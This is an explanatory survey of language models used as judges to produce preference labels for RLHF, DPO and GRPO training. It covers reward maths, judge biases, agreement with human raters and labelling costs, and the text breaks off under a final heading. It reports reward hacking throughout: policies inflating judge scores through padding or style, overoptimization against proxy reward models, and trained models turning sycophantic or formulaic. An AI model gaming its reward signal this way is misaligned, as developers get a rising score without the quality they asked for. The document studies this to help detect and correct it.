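# Language models as judges for preference labels, and how trained models game them through reasoning

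## Preference labels and the training methods that use them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that developers have prompted or fine-tuned to score or compare answers from other language models. Some of its verdicts are used to rank finished models on benchmarks, and others are used in training as preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt is better, or scores an answer so that it can be compared with others. Paid human annotators used to make these labels, but LLM judges now make many of them.

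Training needs such labels because a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then drifted into gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Training the model to imitate good answers helps a good deal, but people have to write those answers. Judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

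A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt is better. For example, suppose a language model writes two answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A correctly explains in one sentence that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. Answer B is three fluent paragraphs that wrongly attribute the effect entirely to air bubbles in the ice. The correct label for this pair is "A is better than B". The language model that wrote the answers and will be trained is called the policy. A reward model is a separate model that learns from many such labels to give any single answer a numerical score.

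The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the policy (the language model being trained) to imitate, and then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the policy now matched the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

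In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does some or all of the labelling. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained a reward model on a mix of human judgements of helpfulness and language-model judgements of harmlessness. The steps after labelling don't have to change, so the same mathematics applies to human and AI feedback.

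### From wins to scores

A label of the form "A is better than B" leaves out the margin of victory. To get from wins to scores, most methods borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score s. The probability that A beats B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose a reward model scores the density answer at 2.0 and the bubbles answer at 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If A is labeled the winner, the loss is about 0.20 and the scores change little. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is about 1.70 and training pushes the scores about four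 and a half times as hard.

Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same probability. A reward model can also add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing how well it fits the labels. A 2.0 on the ice question and a 2.0 on a request for a poem therefore need not mean equal quality.

The formula also assumes, generously, that labellers disagree only by chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used it to draw 300,000 random labels from the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the lower-scoring answer. Reward models trained on these labels still guided selection better as the number of comparisons grew, because random errors tend to cancel. But if a labeller always picks the longer answer, its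 errors all favour length and do not cancel, so the Bradley-Terry fit makes length part of the score.

### Three ways to use the labels

Classic RLHF uses the labels once, to fit the reward model. The policy then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). It maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the sort of answers on which the reward model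 is accurate and prevents it from collapsing into one high-scoring answer. PPO also needs a lot of memory, because it uses a value model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged, this formula gives an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss can then be computed directly from the new and old probabilities of the labelled answers. If β is 0.1 and the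 policy now gives the preferred answer A twice its old probability and answer B half, the implied scores are about +0.07 and −0.07. The implied probability that A wins is only 0.53, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores. The updates are strongest for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Lambert notes that because the loss depends only on this gap, the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

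*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works from scores. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the paper), and a reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes for or against it, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore uses the group's scores in place of PPO's value model. Four answers with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and each advantage applies to every word of its answer. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

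Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. This matters when an LLM judge supplies the scores. If four answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary slightly by chance, GRPO turns that noise into a training signal as strong as one from a large difference in scores. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division but learns less from hard questions on which only one or two attempts succeed.

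Lambert interprets the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning works slightly better than DPO, but that developers use DPO widely because it is simple. In Lambert's view, the data often matter far more than the algorithm.

### What a judge sees, and when

A judge can compare two answers and name the better one (pairwise), or rate a single answer, say 7 out of 10 (pointwise). DPO needs pairs and GRPO needs scores, but it is easy to convert between them. Two ratings give a preference label unless they tie, and an answer's share of wins against its rivals can serve as its score. Rating a group of 64 answers takes 64 judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016.

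A judge may also have a reference answer, a known good answer to compare against. Given a line from a physics textbook, a judge only has to detect that the bubbles answer contradicts it. A reference-free judge sees only the prompt and the answer, so it has to work out the physics itself or else rely on how convincing the answer sounds. Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no useful reference answer. Rubrics are a compromise between the two approaches. Lambert reproduces instructions for a language model to read a question and its reference answer and write 7 to 20 weighted criteria, including penalties for common mistakes. A judge can then check new answers against those criteria without seeing the reference answer.

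Timing probably matters more for exploitation. In one-off labelling, a judge labels a fixed dataset before training starts, and basic DPO then learns from those labels alone. A wrong verdict on the ice pair does some damage, but the judge never scores new answers from the policy, so training can't uncover other mistakes the judge would make. In continuous judging, the judge scores answers as the policy produces them. If it overrates a style of answer, training makes that style more common, and the judge then overrates it again. Continuous judging also takes more judgments. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, and with 64 answers to each, one pass through them produces about 9.2 million scores.

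Classic RLHF collects its labels once, but the reward model trained on them scores new answers throughout. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the labellers saw. Zhong and colleagues describe one remedy, from Lee and colleagues in 2024, in which an off-the-shelf language model gives the reward directly during reinforcement learning. Another is to gather fresh comparisons on the current policy and train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues note that this cycle can repeat indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

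### Reward hacking and the gold standard

All these methods raise a training reward that stands in for what developers want. Reward hacking means raising that reward without improving what it was meant to measure. If the reward model has learned from its labels to score longer answers higher, the policy can get a better score on the ice question by writing three paragraphs where one sentence would do, even though the physics in the answer is no better.

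Researchers cannot detect this from the training reward, because the reward itself is rising. They therefore keep a second evaluator out of the training loop and treat its judgments as correct for the experiment. This gold standard may be an answer key, a panel of people or a stronger model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest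 proxy score is kept. At first the proxy and gold scores rose together, but after a point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Short formulas fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score is d(a − b·d), where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(a − b·log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more labels did better. In their experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early and gave no better gold score for a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

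Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every pair that the proxy learned from, but the policy then writes answers so long that this pattern no longer holds. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. When a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, picking the highest-scoring answers partly selects for noise that happens to raise their scores. If the noise and the quality both follow bell curves and vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the proxy.

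More labels help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 70-billion-parameter gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, another 500-fold increase in labels would bring only about three quarters of the gain from the increase they tested. They tested best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so it is still unknown whether the same relationship holds for a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

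DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers used in place of a gold standard. Correcting the objective for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

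Two things limit how far the 2022 curves apply to LLM judges. First, the gold standard was a reward model, so the setup could not measure any gap between its labels and what people want. Second, Gao and colleagues expected no deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because their policies, all from the GPT-3 family, were too weak for it. They warned that the scaling laws might not hold once policies became capable of it.

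## How a language model produces preference labels, and how well they match human ones

The labels behind the 2022 overoptimization curves came from a reward model. Now the labeller is often a general-purpose language model given a written prompt. Developers choose which answers it compares, which criteria it applies and how to turn its reply into a number, and each choice changes the labels.

### From a prompt to a stored label

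To produce a preference label for the earlier question, "Why does ice float on water?", we first sample candidate answers from the policy or from a pool of other models. Lambert favours answers from the policy's own family of models, because models differ in how they write and training has to correct the policy's own habits. A pool gives more varied pairs. In this example, the policy writes both answers. Answer A is the correct sentence about density, and answer B is the three fluent paragraphs about air bubbles.

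The judge prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) has four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line that prompts the judge to choose one. For the ice pair, the instructions might put factual accuracy first and clarity second, and give no credit for length.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so developers can get more information from a judge than which response it chose. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the end of the prompt and rescaled them to sum to one. They did this with the two responses in both orders and used the average as the label. For example, if response A gets a probability of 0.90 when it comes first and 0.64 when it comes second, its label is 0.77.

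Many commercial providers hide these probabilities, so developers have to read the verdict from the judge's written reply. For such verdicts, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a strict rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. Answer A would win under this rule too.

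A label of 0.77 is a soft label, whereas a hard label records only that A won. With a hard label, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training always pushes them further apart. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.77, which happens at a gap of ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. If the gap is larger than that, training narrows it.

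Soft labels are harder to get when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The judge usually picks a winner in its reasoning, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 even when the case is difficult. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. By the same formula, this limited the gap implied by any label to about 0.4. Without the limit, their trained models gave more extreme responses.

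A judge that rates one answer at a time can also produce a finer label than its single most likely score. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 and computed the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a score of 7 with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 falls on 8 for the first answer and on 6 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Lee and colleagues rescaled the expected score to lie between −1 and 1 and used it directly as a reward.

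Before storing preference pairs, developers can drop ties and pairs where the judge's choice changes when the answers are swapped. They also remove material that would teach the model unwanted behavior or make later tests unreliable. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, developers filtered the preferred answers by topic and for mentions of other companies' models, and removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks. They did not filter the rejected answers, because a bad rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast.

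The ice pair goes into the dataset as a prompt, a chosen answer (A) and a rejected answer (B), along with the 0.77 if the training method can use it. Basic DPO needs only the three texts, but a record with only those no longer shows that the judge's confidence in A was much lower when B came first.

### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and MT-Bench

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of preference labels from a language model. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge model received one randomly chosen principle for each comparison and produced 182,831 labels on harmlessness. The team combined these with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness to train one reward model.

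Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than one trained with human labels for both qualities. Part of the difference arose because the crowdworkers who provided the human labels had rewarded evasive refusals, while those who compared the finished models were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. When training with the new method went on too long, the policy added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

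Lee and colleagues at Google used PaLM 2 models to compare AI labels with human labels for the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. For summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless, against 76% with human labels.

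The largest PaLM 2 judge agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. Training on labels from the smallest judge, which was the same size as the policy, still produced a policy that people preferred to its starting model 68% of the time. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised agreement slightly. Including worked examples in the prompt raised agreement only for harmlessness.

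Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the same dataset. This comparison probably makes the judge look better than it should, because the 78% comes only from summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset.

Zheng and colleagues made the most cited comparison of a language model's preferences with people's. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Before the follow-ups, and excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% and 63%.

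Agreement also varied widely around the average. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were closely matched, and nearly always when one was much better. Training pairs are often nearer the hard end of this range, because two answers from the same policy tend to be similar in quality.

### Where judges supply the labels now

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 use LLM judges in several places, but they also include labels that need neither a judge nor a person. *Olmo 3* has both kinds, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the DPO data for one version. About 125,000 pairs came from a pipeline in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 came from "delta learning", which assumes that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker model's.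 Another 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

Olmo 3's developers used delta learning alone for the version that reasons at length. They paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, partly because too few open reasoning models existed to fill a varied pool. Training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training it to prefer them to the smaller model's answers made it better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found the same pattern when both answers came from models weaker than the one in training. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

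Labeling preference pairs without a judge does not remove bias from the labels. Olmo 3 went along with users' mistaken claims more than twice as often after DPO as before it. Training only on the delta pairs, the half of the data labeled without a judge, produced a more sycophantic model than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

In the reinforcement learning stage, *Olmo 3* combines judge rewards with automatic checks. Its roughly 100,000 prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A program can check a sum or run code, but a judge has to score open-ended chat.

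For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept automatic checks for tasks that are easy to verify and dropped conventional reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek credits this design with robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. Because the same network produces both the answer and its grade, a misconception could affect both.

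Other developers divide the work between two models. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o writes the criteria and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each answer meets them.

Companies still use human labels, though mostly out of public view. According to Lambert, NVIDIA combines human preference data from the contractor Scale AI with feedback from language models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset has 40,500 labelled examples with written human feedback, and *RRC* (2026) used it to train reward models. Lambert also reports that AI companies widely regard human data as a substantial advantage over competitors, and that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels they use for their latest models.

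### Agreement with people in 2026

The largest recent test of judges is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The newest models date from March 2026, and the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of those that had it. (A later section takes up judges that think first.)

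On MT-Bench, with human ties left out, the judges agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time. That is no better than the 85% GPT-4 reached three years earlier, in 2023, probably because people also disagree with each other. If two people agree on only 81% of such pairs, even an excellent judge cannot agree with a randomly chosen voter much more often than that.

Norman and colleagues prefer a statistic that allows for lucky agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

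kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench the 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51, which looks much worse than 85% agreement. Kappa's correction for chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of the drop. With three possible verdicts (A, B or tie), chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out and kappa seems to include.

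If chance agreement is one third, the judges' kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 correspond to raw agreement of about 59% to 67%. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agree 63% of the time on first questions and 67% on follow-ups when ties count. On this benchmark, then, the better judges agree with a human voter about as often as another human does. This is a modest standard, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

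### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict every time for the same input, and valid if its verdicts reflect what they are supposed to measure. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its labels would be useless because they would not depend on what the answers said.

Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had both the highest repeat reliability, at 0.992 out of 1, and the strongest order bias. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Repeating its judgments would not have revealed this bias, because it makes the same mistake on each run.

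In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept the same verdict after the two answers were swapped 65.0% of the time, and 77.5% of the time when its prompt included three worked examples. They warned that better consistency might not mean better accuracy, and left the examples out of their main experiments.

Agreement with people is a better test than consistency, but people can also prefer a wrong answer, which they might do if it is fluent. *JudgeBench* (2024) therefore uses pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. When the benchmark came out, a judge based on GPT-4o chose the correct answer only about 57% of the time.

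The best judges of 2026 do far better, but the gap between judges is now very large. MT-Bench captures little of that gap, as this selection from Norman and colleagues' results shows. Order bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour one position, so Qwen 3 8B's 69% appears as 0.192.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, human ties left out | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Order bias |
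|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it for its agreement with human preferences would get poor labels for mathematics or code. Norman and colleagues recommend testing any judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

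A judge can misgrade answers to a question it can solve itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to mathematics problems, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In some cases GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, although it sometimes copied the mistake into its own working. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then used its solution as a reference for grading.

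### Systematic biases and their corrections

More labels do not cancel a judge's systematic biases, so developers have to look for each one and correct it.

Order bias is the easiest to measure. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%. Among the 2026 judges, order bias ranges from almost zero to 0.192, for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same company can differ widely, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125). The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders. This stops position from deciding the label, but if the judge picks whichever answer comes first, the result is a tie rather than a preference.

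Length bias means favouring longer answers regardless of quality. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and lengthened each with a reworded copy of its list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01, but they used a single judge prompt and ordinary benchmark answers. A policy in training can produce kinds of padding that those answers don't contain. Developers can correct for length by comparing answers of similar length or by adjusting the results statistically.

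Style bias is harder to separate from quality, because people care about style too. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average rating of its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a dataset about 77 times larger raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but left GPT-4's rating almost unchanged, at 6.00. The small dataset had mainly taught the model to write in a style that GPT-4 rated highly. One remedy is to use a rubric that scores facts separately from presentation. Another is to train the judge on pairs that differ only in formatting, as *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did.

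A judge may also favour its own outputs. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to settle the question. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the policy, or to combine the verdicts of judges from several families. DeepSeek went against this advice by letting the policy judge itself.

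A judge may favour a policy's answers even when the two are different models, because models are often related through their training data. For example, if a policy was trained on answers written by GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge may favour the habits the policy learned from them. Researchers call this preference leakage. A judge can also look better than it is when its test labels share an origin with its training data. Yang and colleagues tested JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, on two sets of labels. It matched 78% of the labels in JudgeLM's own test set but only 67% of a set of human labels. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no training as a judge, matched 72% and 70%. The two sets also contain different questions, so shared origins may not explain the whole gap. The basic safeguards are to record which model wrote and labelled each piece of data, and to test the judge on human labels from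 an independent source.

These results also suggest that fine-tuned judges become outdated quickly. PandaLM-7B, another specialised judge from 2023, matched only 66% of the human labels in PandaLM's own test set, so the newer general model, Qwen3-8B, beat both specialists on raw agreement. JudgeLM-7B and Qwen3-8B were level on F1, a measure that gives rare verdicts more weight. The evidence is indirect, because nobody tracked one judge over time. Specialised training can still improve a recent model. Yang and colleagues used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 70% to 77% on the same labels. However, Lambert notes that published training recipes rarely use dedicated judges. Leading general models already get extensive training in judging, so a developer seldom needs a dedicated judge unless the task depends on private information.

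### What human annotators add

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Two human annotators may disagree about the ice answers because one is tired or misreads a sentence. But if one judge model labels the whole dataset and slightly overrates long explanations, that bias affects every label, and a second batch from the same judge would repeat it.

Human labels can also be strongly biased. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, all tended to reward evasive refusals. But people noticed the problem and changed the instructions, whereas a model judge can apply the criterion "prefer the less harmful reply" 182,831 times without detecting that the policy has begun to comfort every hostile user in the same words.

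Annotators also supply information that the judge's training data lacks. A user knows whether an answer solved the problem, and a doctor may know that a common piece of advice is outdated. Lee and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine, law and employment, carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

It is less clear how much human labelling a training run needs. Lee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. Later work that Lambert reviews had more success by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. Human labels cost far more than AI labels, so Lambert advises new projects to start with AI feedback and expects larger ones to add human labels later.

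## What labels cost, from human annotators to judges that reason

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The gap narrows when the judge writes out its reasoning, because each label then costs more. The total cost also grows quickly when a judge has to score every answer a policy produces during reinforcement learning.

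### Human labels

The price of a human label depends on how much the annotator has to read and know. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying crowdworkers about 8 cents per label to classify TikTok comments for hate speech, while GPT-5.2 did the same for about a tenth of a cent. Comparing two long answers takes more time than classifying a comment. Digital Divide Data, a company that sells annotation, quotes from well under a dollar to several dollars for a general comparison, and "substantially more" for legal, medical or financial ones.

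The consultancy AI Superior puts the rate for specialists at $50 to $200 or more an hour, compared with $10 to $15 for basic labelling. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check two answers, one label costs roughly $8 to $33 or more. Neither company documents actual payments, but their figures are in line with Lambert's.

A set of 100,000 human labels costs $100,000 at $1 each, or $1 million at $10 each. At five minutes per comparison, the work would occupy one person full-time for about four years. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Daniel Kang estimates that high-quality human data for this stage of training costs more than the computing does.

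### The bill for 100,000 judged pairs

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for tokens the model reads and a higher one, often five times as much, for tokens it writes. *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the terms that make up a judge's bill, which combine as follows:

cost = pairs × calls per pair × retries × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

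The retry term is 1 if every call succeeds. Suppose the instructions take 300 tokens, the prompt 100 and each answer 400. The judge then reads 1,200 tokens per pair, or 120 million for the whole dataset. A judge that gives only a verdict writes about 10 tokens per pair. For a reasoning judge, 1,000 is a reasonable guess, since the most thorough judge tested in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 982 tokens of thinking.

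OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. With reasoning, reading the pairs costs 120 × $8 = $960 and writing the verdicts costs 100 × $40 = $4,000. Judging each pair in both orders, the usual correction for order bias, doubles the total from $4,960 to $9,920. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The human rows assume one label per pair.

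| Labeller | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens written per judgment | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, $10 a label | – | – | $1,000,000 | – |
| Human annotator, $1 a label | – | – | $100,000 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning | $8 / $40 | 1,000 | $4,960 | $9,920 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | $4 / $20 | 1,000 | $2,480 | $4,960 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, reasoning | $2 / $10 | 1,000 | $1,240 | $2,480 |
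| GPT-6.2 Sol, bare verdict | $2 / $10 | 10 | $250 | $500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, bare verdict | $0.10 / $0.50 | 10 | $12.50 | $25 |

A verdict without reasoning still costs less than a cent, as Lambert reported, even when the judge compares the two responses in both orders. With reasoning, judging both orders with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about ten cents, a tenth of the price of the cheapest human label in the table. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, where the customer can wait for the results, so judging both orders in a batch costs the same as judging one order at full price.

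Actual bills may be somewhat lower. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), judges scored 16 answers to each prompt. This cost $0.083 per prompt for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and $0.131 for Claude Opus 5.5, or roughly 0.5 and 0.8 cents per score. These costs are lower partly because a judge scoring one answer has less to read than a judge comparing two.

### Judging throughout reinforcement learning

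Labelling the 100,000 pairs is a one-time cost. With continuous judging, the cost grows with every answer the policy samples, and slow batch jobs are unsuitable because each training update has to wait for the judge's verdicts.

Liu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts prompts, as it normally does in the software they used, a full run needs about 9.8 million verdicts. Human verdicts at $1 each would cost $9.8 million. A reasoning judge that reads 800 tokens and writes 1,000 for each answer would cost about $114,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $456,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

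Liu and colleagues instead ran small judges on their own hardware. Four machines with eight A100 GPUs each served the reasoning judge for about 120 hours, or about 3,840 GPU-hours. Training the policy took the same amount, so the judge accounted for half the GPU time, at about 1.4 GPU-seconds per verdict. The judge's figures count the capacity reserved for it, which it may not have fully used.

A judge can need as much hardware as the policy because it also has to write. The policy's answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the judge could then write up to 4,096 tokens about each one. In Subramanian's timings on a laptop GPU, a 4-billion-parameter model with up to about 4,000 tokens for reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, while a model of the same size that wrote nothing took 0.7 seconds. The reasoning model was right on 84% of JudgeBench pairs and the other model on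 about 68%.

Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, at least on a fixed test. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge and measured their agreement with a much larger model on a scale where 100 is perfect. The version that wrote 43 tokens on average scored 79.9, and the one that wrote 200 scored 86.0. The third wrote 982 tokens, nearly five times as many as the second, and scored 89.3, a gain of only 3.3 points.

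### Why comparing in pairs costs more

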